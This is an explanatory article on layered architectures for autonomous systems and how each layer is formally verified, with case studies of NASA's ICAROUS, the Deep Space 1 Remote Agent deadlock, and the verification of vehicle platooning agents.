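# Layered architectures for autonomous agents and the verification of each layer

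## What the layers are and what it means to verify one

A layered architecture divides an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when, into layers that work at different levels of detail. One layer chooses goals and actions, another carries them out, and in many systems a further layer coordinates the rest or keeps them within limits. Engineers have built spacecraft, road vehicles, robots and software agents this way. This makes a large system easier to build and change, and lets engineers verify it layer by layer. To verify a layer is to show that it, or a model of it, meets a stated property, by proof or exhaustive search rather than by sampling test runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes verification from validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' needs; a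 verified system can still fail validation.

### An aircraft in three layers

When an unmanned aircraft flies a parcel across a city, an onboard decision-maker picks the route and chooses what to do if something goes wrong, such as diverting to another landing site. This is the **agent layer**, the part of a system that generates behaviour by choosing goals, plans or actions. An autopilot follows the route by adjusting the motors many times a second. This is the **control layer**, which turns a chosen action into continuous commands to motors and other hardware. A supervisor can refuse a turn into closed airspace, or take over when the aircraft is about to hit something. It belongs to the **manager layer**, which supervises or coordinates agents by permitting, blocking, replacing or assigning their actions.

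ICAROUS, NASA's software for small unmanned aircraft, comes close to this. It runs on a companion computer and, according to NASA's documentation, relies on a separate autopilot for flight control, sending it manoeuvres to avoid conflicts. In *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe monitors that detect problems, such as other traffic or an approaching geofence (a virtual boundary the aircraft must not cross), and resolvers that compute ways to avoid them. A decision-making application chooses which resolver to trigger and ignores the mission software until the conflict is over.

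That application does two jobs that people call managing. Choosing the resolver is coordination, which decides who does what and when. Overriding the mission is supervision, which decides what is allowed. The textbook chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures* describes a pure form of each. The pure coordinator is a hierarchical control system, a tree of controllers in which each node passes commands down to its subordinates and reports back up. The pure supervisor is a governor, which approves or rejects an action or plan that another system has proposed. The difference matters for verification because the two jobs tend to fail differently. When a coordinator fails, usually something that should have happened doesn't, whereas a failed supervisor lets through something forbidden or, less dramatically, stops something harmless.

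Managers also sit in different places. A coordinator normally sits above the agents and hands them work. A supervisor may sit between the agent and the world, as in what Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance, where a mechanism passes on the main controller's command if it is safe and changes or replaces it if not. In their opening example, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The agent in this case was human, and the mechanism did not depend on how he flew. The same kind of filter can also check higher-level decisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that tests whether a high-level command still leaves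 the car able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

Layer names vary between architectures and don't establish which layer controls which, so it is safer to look at what a component can do to the others than at its label. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, has a deliberator, a sequencer and a controller, and notes that the corresponding layers in another group's design, 3T, are the planning, sequencing and skill layers. Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, call their layers decision, executive and functional. Supervisors are called monitors, governors, arbiters or shields. For software agents the usual word is orchestrator, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has an orchestration layer, in a design where an agent must have every sensitive act validated and receive a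 token before executing it under monitoring. Control can differ even between similar architectures. In Gat's own architecture the sequencer controlled the planner, while in 3T the planner controlled the sequencer.

### Why engineers keep the layers apart

The oldest reason for layering is speed. An aircraft needs constant corrections to stay stable, and a route planner that must look far ahead can't supply them fast enough. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes the resulting pattern: slow logical decisions at the top, trajectory planning at a moderate rate in the middle, and fast feedback control at the bottom. The feedback control has to be simple enough to compute in real time.

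Gat explains the layers by what each one stores. A plan is a set of predictions, and the world may change while the planner is still working. Early robots that planned first and then executed the plan blindly led to what he calls "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press the emergency stop. Robots that stored nothing had the opposite problem. If the sonar missed a wall for a moment, the robot acted as if the wall were gone. The three-layer designs therefore put algorithms with no memory in the controller, those that store information about the past in the sequencer, and those that predict the future in the deliberator.

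The layers also differ in that the decision-maker makes discrete choices while the autopilot controls continuous motion. The autopilot works with numbers that vary continuously, such as airspeed and pitch. The decision-maker rarely uses those numbers directly and instead works with facts that are true or false, such as whether the battery is low or the runway is closed. In the textbook chapter's satellite example, the agent reasons from "a thruster is broken" while the control system works from a fuel pressure of 65.3. This difference matters most for verification because a computer can exhaustively search a program that moves among a finite number of situations, whereas verifying continuous motion requires the mathematics of differential equations.

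Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, drew the consequence in a diagram that gives each layer its own method:

| Layer | What it contains | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | High-level reasoning, planning, cooperation | Formal verification of the decisions |
| Control | Control systems, neural networks | Mathematical analysis, with testing in simulation |
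| Hardware | Sensors, actuators, propulsion | Testing in real environments |

The diagram has no box for a manager. The method in the top row of the table suits a manager that applies discrete rules to discrete actions, but a manager that filters motor commands needs the mathematics of the second row. The evidence for a whole system is likely to be uneven, since only the top row relies on formal verification alone. Fisher, Dennis and Webster state explicitly that their guarantees concern the agent's decisions and not the overall effects of those decisions, and the properties they check are about what the agent believes.

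### Four ways to check, two kinds of property

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at what happens. It works on anything, including the finished aircraft, but it covers only the cases somebody ran.

Model checking is an automatic search of every reachable state of a program or model for a violation of a property. Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, list three possible outcomes. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds of the model. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the fault. If it runs out of memory or time first, whether the property holds remains unknown. The third outcome is common because the number of states multiplies with every variable added. A counterexample still needs interpreting, since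 the error may be in the design, the model of the design, or the way the property was written.

In proof, or theorem proving, a person builds a mathematical argument and a program checks each step. The argument often rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proof can deal with infinitely many states, so it suits algorithms that compute with positions and speeds. NASA used it for most of the core algorithms in ICAROUS. However, proof takes expertise. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a failed proof yields no counterexample to explain the failure.

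A runtime monitor checks a property of the system as it runs, and may intervene. It needs only the property and the current data, not a model of everything the system could do. Dutle, Muñoz and colleagues (2020) describe a project to generate such monitors for ICAROUS using formal methods. A monitor that only detects violations can't report one until it has happened. To prevent a collision, a monitor has to act on an earlier condition, and somebody has to verify that the condition comes early enough.

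What these methods check is mostly of two kinds. A **safety property** requires that something bad never happens, and a **liveness property** that something good eventually happens. Temporal logic, the usual notation, writes □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". For the parcel aircraft, a safety property might be

□ (taxiing → has clearance)

which reads: at every moment, if the aircraft is taxiing, it has clearance to taxi. A liveness property might be

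□ (takes off → ◇ lands)

or: whenever the aircraft takes off, it lands at some later time. Whoever verifies a supervisor needs both kinds. A supervisor that blocks every action satisfies any number of safety properties, and Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that keeps the airspace free of conflicts by grounding all aircraft.

### How a crude model can prove something about a real part

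Model checking the decision-maker is difficult because its behaviour depends on the autopilot and the weather, and no one has an exact model of either. The standard solution is to represent each with an **over-approximation**, a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real component and possibly more.

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, uses a traffic light as an example. The real light cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", produces a light that can step from red to go, from go to go (the old step from green to yellow), and from go to red (the old step from yellow to red). The merged light loses some information because it doesn't specify how many times go may follow go.

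In the merged model, the only step out of red leads to "go", so no run shows red twice in a row. The same property holds for the real light, because replacing green and yellow with "go" in any of its runs gives a run of the merged model. If a run of the real light showed red twice in a row, the corresponding run of the merged model would too, which is impossible.

The argument works in only one direction. A pass on an over-approximation is conclusive, at least for properties that must hold on all runs, but a failure may come from the light itself or only from the model. For example, the real light always returns to red, which is a liveness property, □◇ red. The merged model violates it because red, go, go, go, forever, is one of its runs. No real light of this design behaves that way, so the counterexample is spurious, and the remedy is to restore some of the lost detail and search again.

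An engineer can verify one layer without modelling the others faithfully by checking it against every input they might send. Fisher, Dennis and Webster work out which perceptions could reach their agent and let the model checker try every combination. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) likewise puts the agent inside a coarse over-approximation of its environment. If the agent behaves properly for every input the model allows, it also behaves properly with the real autopilot and in real weather, provided that the model allows every input they can produce.

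Often, however, a layer's property does not hold for every input that might arrive. Raïs and colleagues model a robot that has one skill, moving a given distance, and cannot recharge, so it must eventually stop moving. But when they replace the functional layer with a model that permits any sequence of events, this property fails, because nothing in that model drains the battery. They repair it in two ways. The first adds detail to the model, so that each metre uses two units of charge and the move fails when the charge runs low. The second keeps the crude model and weakens the claim to say that if the battery eventually stays critical forever, the robot eventually stops moving for good. Both versions pass. The second needs a much smaller model, but someone still has to show that real batteries run down. Even for the first, someone has to prove that the abstract models match the code, which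 Raïs and colleagues list as future work.

### Contracts, and whether the pieces add up

The weakened claim has the form of a **contract**, which states what a layer assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The autopilot's contract might assume that the wind stays below some speed and guarantee that the aircraft reaches each waypoint. The decision-maker's might assume that the aircraft reaches the waypoints it chooses and guarantee that every flight ends at a permitted landing site. When the two are combined, the autopilot's guarantee supplies the decision-maker's assumption, leaving only the assumption about the wind. This is an **environment assumption**, a statement about the world outside the verified part on which the result depends. Fisher, Dennis and Webster reason this way about a satellite. They verify the agent's choices on the assumption that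 an order to return to its path eventually puts the satellite back on it, and leave that assumption to separate analysis of the path planner. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) formalizes this matching of guarantees to assumptions mathematically.

Matching contracts takes care, because every layer can meet its contract while the system as a whole fails. Suppose the decision-maker's contract is to send a route once the autopilot reports ready, and the autopilot's is to report ready once it has a route. Both contracts are met, but the aircraft never takes off. A contract's assumptions can also be false. Balachandran and colleagues write that verified algorithms ensure correct behaviour "under appropriate operational and environmental assumptions", and they want testing to concentrate on whether those assumptions are realistic. This division of labour is sensible, but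 it makes the guarantee for the whole aircraft depend partly on tests.

To tell whether verified layers make a verified system, we need to know which layer was verified and by what method. We also need to know what the result assumed about the other layers, and whether anyone checked that they satisfy those assumptions.

ICAROUS shows why the answer isn't automatically yes. Its geofencing and traffic-avoidance algorithms had been formally verified, but the module that decides which function runs when had a fault. The routine that should engage the flight plan after take-off never started by itself, so the developers had added code to run it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz modelled that module and two of its neighbours in Spin, a model checker. Spin found a run in which the software looped forever with every trigger false. The routine was waiting for a status variable to read "flight", but no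 code ever set it to that value. After they fixed this, the routine set the same flight plan repeatedly, and after they fixed that, its closing step never ran. The fourth version of the model met the properties they had written. They made the same changes in an experimental copy of the real code, which passed 43 of the project's 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic monitor, which they had left out of the model.

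## Deep Space 1: one part checked, a sibling part deadlocked in flight

NASA had used Spin on an autonomous system long before ICAROUS. In 1997 a group at its Ames Research Center used it to check part of the Remote Agent, the software that took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth. According to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, this was the first time artificial intelligence software had been in primary command of a spacecraft. The check found real errors, but the agent later froze in flight because of the same kind of error in code the group hadn't checked.

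### A planner, an executive and a diagnosis program

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the only two goals in the agent's mission profile: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine.

Three programs turned such goals into commands. The planner determined which tasks would achieve the goals and when each could run. To determine the probe's position, for instance, it had to schedule pictures of asteroids and the turns needed to point the camera at them. The executive ran the plan by breaking each task into individual commands, sending them to the flight software and checking that they had worked. The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands with the sensor readings and used a model of the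 spacecraft to infer the state of each part. If a switch had stuck, Livingstone could suggest a repair. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

These three programs made up the agent layer. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) describes the control layer beneath them, real-time software that ran loops such as the one holding the spacecraft at a fixed angle. Monitors sorted continuous readings into a few ranges and passed the results up to the agent.

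The manager layer was a small task in the flight software called the Remote Agent Experiment (RAX) manager. It carried every message between the agent and the spacecraft, and it could start the agent, stop it cleanly, or kill it if something went wrong. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues call this arrangement a "safety net" in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection software, disabled the whole experiment. The designers set the agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the fault protection so that the agent had the first chance to fix a problem. If the agent took too long, fault protection would terminate it and deal with the fault directly.

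With this cut-off in place, the team saw only two ways for the agent to harm the spacecraft: it could use up memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or it could send a bad command. They tested the first by having the agent run a script that consumed those resources. Engineers checked for the second by reviewing the commands from normal runs, and a program compared those commands with the flight rules. The case for the supervisor therefore rested on tests and reviews, without a proof.

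### The 1997 check

The Ames group checked the executive's core services, which let many tasks run at once. Tasks can conflict, for example when one needs the camera on and another needs it off. A task that needs some property of the spacecraft, such as "camera on", must therefore lock that property in a table before bringing it about. The property may still stop holding later, for example if a switch fails. To detect this, a background program called the daemon sleeps until something changes in the lock table or in the database of what is currently true, and then compares the two. If a locked property no longer holds, the executive has to interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

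Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP, the executive's programming language, to a 500-line model, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Spin suited the problem because, as Holzmann explains in *Using SPIN*, it proves or disproves properties of concurrent systems, in which several processes run side by side. When processes share a computer, the scheduler may pause one of them after almost any step and run another. Spin searches every order of steps the model allows, not just the one that happens to occur in a test.

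The group checked two properties. The release property required every task to release all its locks before it terminated. They wrote it as an assertion at the end of each task, and it is a safety property. The abort property required that if a locked property broke, every task relying on it would be terminated:

□ (property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

This is a liveness property, of the same form as the rule that an aircraft which takes off eventually lands.

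Spin led them to five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The release error occurred because the developers had made tasks release their locks when the daemon interrupted them, but hadn't protected the releasing code itself. If the daemon interrupted a task while that code was running, the task ended with the lock still in place. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the concurrency errors.

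Most of the effort went into building the model, which took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Verification took about one week. The individual searches were tiny by today's standards, covering 3,000 to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

The group built the model by judgement, which was its weakness. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and properties. They did not prove that the model was an over-approximation, and they acknowledge that they may have removed errors along with the detail. They could still check each error they found against the LISP code, and every one was there. A clean pass would have been much weaker evidence, because the fault might have been in something they had dropped.

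### How the daemon missed an event

One of the three abort errors matters most for the later deadlock in flight. The daemon must not sleep through a change that arrives while it is busy checking. Each type of event has a counter that goes up with every signal, and the daemon saves the total of the counters. Before sleeping, it compares the saved total with the current one and checks again if they differ.

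Suppose both totals stand at 7:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system | Current total | Saved total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks the lock table and finds everything consistent | No change | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Compares the totals, which match, so its next step is to sleep | No change | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Has not yet gone to sleep | A locked property breaks and a signal goes out | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | No change | 8 | 7 |

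The signal in step 3 has no effect because the daemon isn't asleep yet. The counter records the event, but the daemon has already checked it. The daemon then sleeps while some task still relies on a property that no longer holds, and only another event will wake it. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two things happens first.

The group suggested putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt. A signal then arrives either before the comparison, in which case the totals differ, or after the daemon has gone to sleep, in which case the signal wakes it.

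### The flight

The agent's formal qualification relied on testing, and the 1997 work counted only as a feasibility study. The planner's tests assumed that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, while real turns could take over an hour. The mission also compressed the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the slack that had made planning easy. The planner might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. The team used its knowledge of the planner's model to pick 88 test cases around the moments when the shape of the plan would change. From the results, the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of start times, and prepared procedures for such failures.

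At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999, telemetry confirmed that the agent had taken control. It made a plan, replanned around a simulated fault in the camera switch, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At around seven the next morning, it became apparent that the agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The executive was blocked, but the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were healthy. By then the agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

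The executive's low-level commands still worked, so the team used them to find out more before stopping the experiment. By late afternoon they had traced the fault to two threads, or concurrent tasks, in the code that executes plans. Thread A ran a loop much like the daemon's. It tested whether a new event had arrived, waited if none had, and then sent a signal to thread B. Thread B needed that signal before it would produce the next event. In flight, B's event arrived after A's test but before A's wait. The threads deadlocked because A went to sleep waiting for an event that had already happened, and B waited for a signal that A could send only when awake.

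The daemon in the 1997 model would have woken at the next change in the lock table or the database, so the small gap in the code could only delay a check. The same gap could stop the whole plan in thread A, because the thread's only source of new events was waiting for thread A.

The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Nicola Muscettola, one of the agent's developers, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Havelund and colleagues note that testers don't control the scheduling, which is highly sensitive to conditions such as what other tasks are running. Thousands more runs on the same testbeds might well not have triggered the deadlock either.

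Ground controllers could keep the spacecraft safe without understanding the deadlock, because whatever went wrong inside the agent, they could disable it and run the spacecraft with the ordinary flight software. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was an important factor in persuading the mission to allow the experiment. The deadlock was a mild test of this arrangement, though, because the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. It also shows a limit of supervisors that only vet commands. The sign of trouble was a missing command, so such a supervisor would have had nothing to refuse.

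Cutting the agent off left the experiment incomplete. The team wrote a patch for the bug and, in about ten hours overnight, designed and tested a six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives. Mission managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough. Since the deadlock had never occurred on the ground, a repeat within six hours seemed very unlikely. The agent therefore ran again on Friday 21 May with the bug unfixed and a contingency procedure in place, and it met the remaining 30% of its objectives.

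That run hit a different fault. A message about the ion engine's state was lost between the flight software and the RAX manager, so the agent's estimate no longer matched the engine's actual state. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Repeating the readings periodically would have solved the problem, but the team had considered this out of scope for an experiment. The mismatch was harmless. A proof about the executive that assumed messages would be delivered would not have helped, because the false assumption concerned another part of the system.

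### Finding the bug again over a weekend

The flight team gave the Ames group the executive's source code that same Friday, without saying where the fault was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group knew only that the failure involved "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process. The group decided to finish before the flight team returned on Monday and not to contact them until then.

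They split into readers and modellers. The readers extracted about 700 suspicious lines from the code and passed them to the modellers without pointing out the suspected fault. By Sunday morning the modellers had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder then converted the model for Spin. The group had built this tool after 1997 to avoid translating programs by hand, and other researchers later used it on agent programs. Spin reported the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

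This is good evidence that a model checker can demonstrate a suspected fault within a weekend. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the bug before the flight, because they knew something had gone wrong and roughly where, and both readers and modellers recognised the pattern from 1997. That let them concentrate on one fragment, which took only about two hours to reduce to a small model.

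The Java model also contained an informal shortcut. A counter that rises forever gives infinitely many states, so the modellers made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If exactly three events arrived between two readings of this counter, it would appear unchanged, whereas the real counter would have risen by three. The deadlock they found didn't depend on this shortcut, but if they had found no errors, they would have had to ask whether the shortcut had hidden one.

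The group later developed a tool that replaces such shortcuts with justified abstractions. For this program, the tool removes the counters and keeps only facts about them, such as whether the saved count equals the current one. If the two are equal and an event arrives, that fact becomes false. An automatic prover checks whether the remaining facts determine the new value. If they don't, the model allows both true and false, and Spin explores both. The result is a genuine over-approximation with finitely many states, although a person still has to choose facts precise enough for the property in question.

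### Code written after the check

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 effort had not covered the faulty code. The effort was meant to evaluate the technology, and the group had neither the mandate nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The developers also wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The earlier result was correct for the code it covered, but it did not apply to a new loop elsewhere in the executive, even though that loop repeated a mistake the group had already diagnosed and explained how to fix.

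Ron Garret, who designed the executive's special-purpose language and published at the time as Erann Gat, gives a further explanation in *LISP in Space*, a CoRecursive podcast interview recorded long afterwards. He recalls a formal proof that programs written in the language could not deadlock, provided that programmers used only the language's own constructs. A colleague who couldn't get the behaviour he needed from those constructs called a lower-level LISP function instead, and Garret blames himself for not having made the restriction clear. If he is right, the proof did not hold for the flight code because nobody enforced its assumption. His account needs some caution because he describes his memory of the details as fuzzy, and he recalls the team reviving the blocked run and letting it continue, whereas according to reports from the time they stopped it.

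The flight team concentrated its formal testing on the models of the spacecraft and tested the reasoning engines, the general-purpose programs that use those models, only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues defend this for code that has run unchanged for years with many different models, but add that "newer code does not come with the same quality assurance". They recommend formally verifying the engines, especially concurrent ones such as the executive. This would be expensive, but the engines stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions could share the cost.

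## A vehicle platoon: checking each driver agent and the group's timing separately

The Ames group checked hand-written models of the Remote Agent's code, so even if they had found no errors, the code could still have contained a fault that the model left out. Researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Sheffield tried to avoid this problem by model checking the decision-making agent's own code. One of their test cases was a platoon, a line of road vehicles in which a professional driver controls the first and the others follow automatically. The code check was so slow that they could run it on only one vehicle's agent at a time, and it couldn't handle deadlines. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) therefore checks the whole group's timing on a simpler model and proves a theorem that combines the two results.

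### Agents made of beliefs, goals and plans

Each vehicle's agent is a program in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. Its beliefs are a stored list of facts that come from sensors, messages and the program's own inferences. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms have exact meanings. For example, an agent believes that it has changed lane if that fact is in its list or follows from the list by the program's rules, whether or not the vehicle has moved.

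The programmer also supplies plans. In GWENDOLEN, the BDI language of the platoon agents, a plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. One plan of a vehicle that wants to join runs roughly like this:

- Trigger: the agent acquires the goal of joining the platoon.
- Guard: the agent does not believe that it has the leader's agreement.
- Body: switch speed and steering to manual, send the leader a request, and wait for the agreement.

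The agent repeatedly reads its sensors and messages, updates its beliefs, picks an intention, finds the first plan that fits and carries out one step. A goal such as joining stays active until the agent believes it has succeeded. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the plan above applies again, so the agent returns to manual control and sends a new request. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, the journal version of the same paper, that BDI agents have no built-in way to learn or to devise new plans. This makes them less flexible, but it also means that the agent will later run the same program that the model checker searched.

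### Running the real code on every input

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) builds on Java PathFinder, which the Ames group first wrote to translate Java programs for Spin. Later versions of Java PathFinder run the program directly, on a special version of the software that executes Java code. This software records each point where the program could take more than one path, and returns later to try the others. GWENDOLEN programs run on an interpreter written in Java, so AJPF can search the agent's actual code and check its beliefs, goals and actions at every step.

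*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends GWENDOLEN and AJPF because the code they check is the code that will run. Earlier tools lacked this advantage. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant work on model checking BDI programs translated a variant of the agent language AgentSpeak into Spin's modelling language. AJPF's check also takes place before the mission, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

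The agent's inputs come from outside the program, so in the simplest arrangement a small Java environment chooses them at random, and AJPF follows every possible choice. Dennis gives an example with two plans in a later overview, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. One plan stops the vehicle if the agent believes there is an obstacle, and the other follows a path if the agent believes there is a path. Each input is either true or false, so there are four cases. If the programmer has put the plans in the wrong order, the agent behaves properly in three of them but drives on when there is both a path and an obstacle.

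Dennis says that errors of this kind, which appear when several things happen at once, are typical of what the method finds. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report one from a satellite agent. If a broken fuel line knocked the satellite off its path, and it received a message to go elsewhere while recovering, the agent could try to move to two places at once. The team found this error when a proof failed.

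### From what happens to what the agent believes

A safety property normally concerns the world, but AJPF sees only the agent. The Liverpool group therefore changed the property. Where B means "the agent believes", they replaced

□ ¬bad

with

□ B ¬bad

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* explains the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Taken literally, the formula is stronger, because it requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no sensors would satisfy the quoted wording without being any safer, since it never believes that anything bad is happening. Liveness properties change in the same way, from "something good eventually happens" to "the agent eventually believes that it has happened".

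*Practical Verification* defends the change on practical grounds. A proof about the world needs a model of the world, and such models contain assumptions buried so deep in the code that users, and sometimes even the modellers, may not notice them. Proving something about the agent's choices takes only a list of the inputs the agent could receive, and any further assumption has to be stated explicitly and separately.

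Fisher, Dennis and Webster also compare agents with human pilots. Aircraft certification usually assumes, without checking, that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can check whether this is true of an agent. They can also distinguish an agent that chose a course it believed to be dangerous from one that had no way of knowing about the danger.

False beliefs can still cause crashes. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives an example with two cars approaching each other. One wants to turn across the other's path, which is safe if the other car is fast, because it will already have passed, but not if it is slow. The turning car takes red cars to be fast and blue ones to be slow, but at a distance its sensor swaps the two colours. It therefore mistakes a slow blue car for a fast red one and believes that it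 should turn. In the example, the sensor corrects itself before the car has to decide. If it didn't, the car would turn and crash, even though it never chose an action that it believed to be unsafe.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this and leave the accuracy of the beliefs to a separate analysis. Telling bad choices from false beliefs helps an investigator work out which component to fix, but it doesn't prevent a crash caused by a false belief. Rakow instead requires beliefs that are good enough for the system to achieve its goals whatever its surroundings do, and proves that a computer can decide whether such a system is possible in a given setting. This requirement is stronger, but it needs a model of the setting, which the belief-based approach was meant to avoid.

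### How a robot's beliefs lead to a trapped person

*Practical Verification* shows how to get from beliefs back to the world with a small search-and-rescue robot. The robot looks for a person in a grid of three by three squares. It moves to a square that it hasn't checked, and repeats this until it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. With random sightings as input, AJPF proved that

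□ ¬B human → for every square, ◊ B at(square)

In words, if the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each square there is a moment when it believes it is there. This leaves open where the robot has really been. Three assumptions close the gap:

- The robot believes that it sees the human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes that it is in a square exactly when it is.
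- The human stays in one square.

It follows that the robot eventually finds the human. Suppose it never believed it saw one. By AJPF's result, it would at some point believe it was in the human's square, and since its beliefs about its position are correct, it would be there. The human never moves, so both would be in that square and the robot would believe it saw a human, a contradiction. The robot must therefore believe at some point that it sees the human, and since its sightings are correct, the two are then in the same square.

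An automatic theorem prover confirmed the argument for the nine-square grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the human could crawl from an unsearched square into one that the robot has already left. The first assumption is doubtful in practice, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that sensors might miss a survivor under rubble. But the assumptions are listed, so anyone can read and dispute them, which is much harder when they are hidden in a simulator.

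The method extends to two agents. Suppose a second robot lifts rubble. AJPF can show separately that the searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, once it receives such a message, eventually believes that the person is free. If every message arrives, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. Checking the agents separately also keeps each state space small, since two agents with a thousand states each could have a million states together.

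### How a vehicle joins

In the platoon, the agent layer is the decision-making agents in the following vehicles. The agent in the lead vehicle is the manager layer. It coordinates the vehicles by telling them when to open and close gaps, and supervises them by requiring its permission to join or leave, except in an emergency. The control layer in each vehicle is the feedback controllers for speed and steering. A program between the agent and these controllers turns sensor readings into true-or-false facts and the agent's instructions into commands.

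Suppose that a vehicle, J, wants to join in front of another, X. Kamali and colleagues set out the following protocol:

1. J sends the leader a request that includes the position it wants.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to make room.
3. When the leader learns that there is enough space, about 17 metres, it sends J its agreement.
4. J's driver changes lane by hand.
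5. J's agent turns on automatic speed control, and J moves up behind the vehicle ahead.
6. Once J is within 20 metres of that vehicle, its agent turns on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres, and when this is done it confirms to J that it has joined.

The leader handles one request at a time because overlapping requests can be dangerous. In the journal version's example, one vehicle drops back to leave while the vehicle behind it drops back to let another in. If the first vehicle leaves before the newcomer has joined, the platoon has a very large gap, and closing it could cause a crash with the newcomer.

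### Checking one driver's agent

The first requirement on J is that it must not start changing lane until it has the leader's agreement. With G for "has the goal", D for "does" and W for "unless", a simplified version of the formula is

□ (G join → (¬D change lane W B agreement))

Whenever J has the goal of joining, it does not start the lane change unless it believes that it has the agreement.

Kamali and colleagues mostly write their properties in a simpler form: if J always wants to join and never believes it has the agreement, it never changes lane. This form can also catch an agent that changes lane before receiving its agreement, as long as the inputs in the check include an otherwise identical run where the agreement never comes. Suppose the agent changes lane in the fifth second and receives its agreement in the tenth. That run doesn't violate the simpler form. But the agent's decision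 can't depend on later inputs, so it also changes lane in the fifth second of the run without the agreement, which does violate it.

AJPF also proved that J turns on automatic speed control only if it believes it has changed lane, and automatic steering only if it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. A liveness property, which an agent that did nothing would fail, states that if J's request eventually brings an agreement and J is not yet in the right lane, J eventually starts the lane change.

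The platoon agent is small, with 28 beliefs, 14 actions and messages, and 12 goals, but trying every combination of inputs was infeasible. The team instead supplied the inputs from two automata, which are models with a finite number of states and steps between them. One represents the vehicle's responses to the agent's actions, and the other messages from the other agents. With these inputs, the agent check took about 12 hours in 2016. The journal version gives about 20 minutes, although its conclusion mentions 12 hours for some properties.

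The automata produce only inputs that are plausible in practice, and in the journal version Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover completely unanticipated input. This is clearly weaker than the original idea of checking the agent against any input.

### Adding clocks

AJPF can't express a deadline such as "within 90 seconds", so the team checked timing with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are automata with clocks. A step in a timed automaton may require a clock to have reached a certain value, and it may reset the clock to zero. For instance, the model vehicle starts a clock when it begins a lane change, and it can report success only when the clock reads between 15 and 25 seconds. UPPAAL covers every moment in that interval rather than a few sample values.

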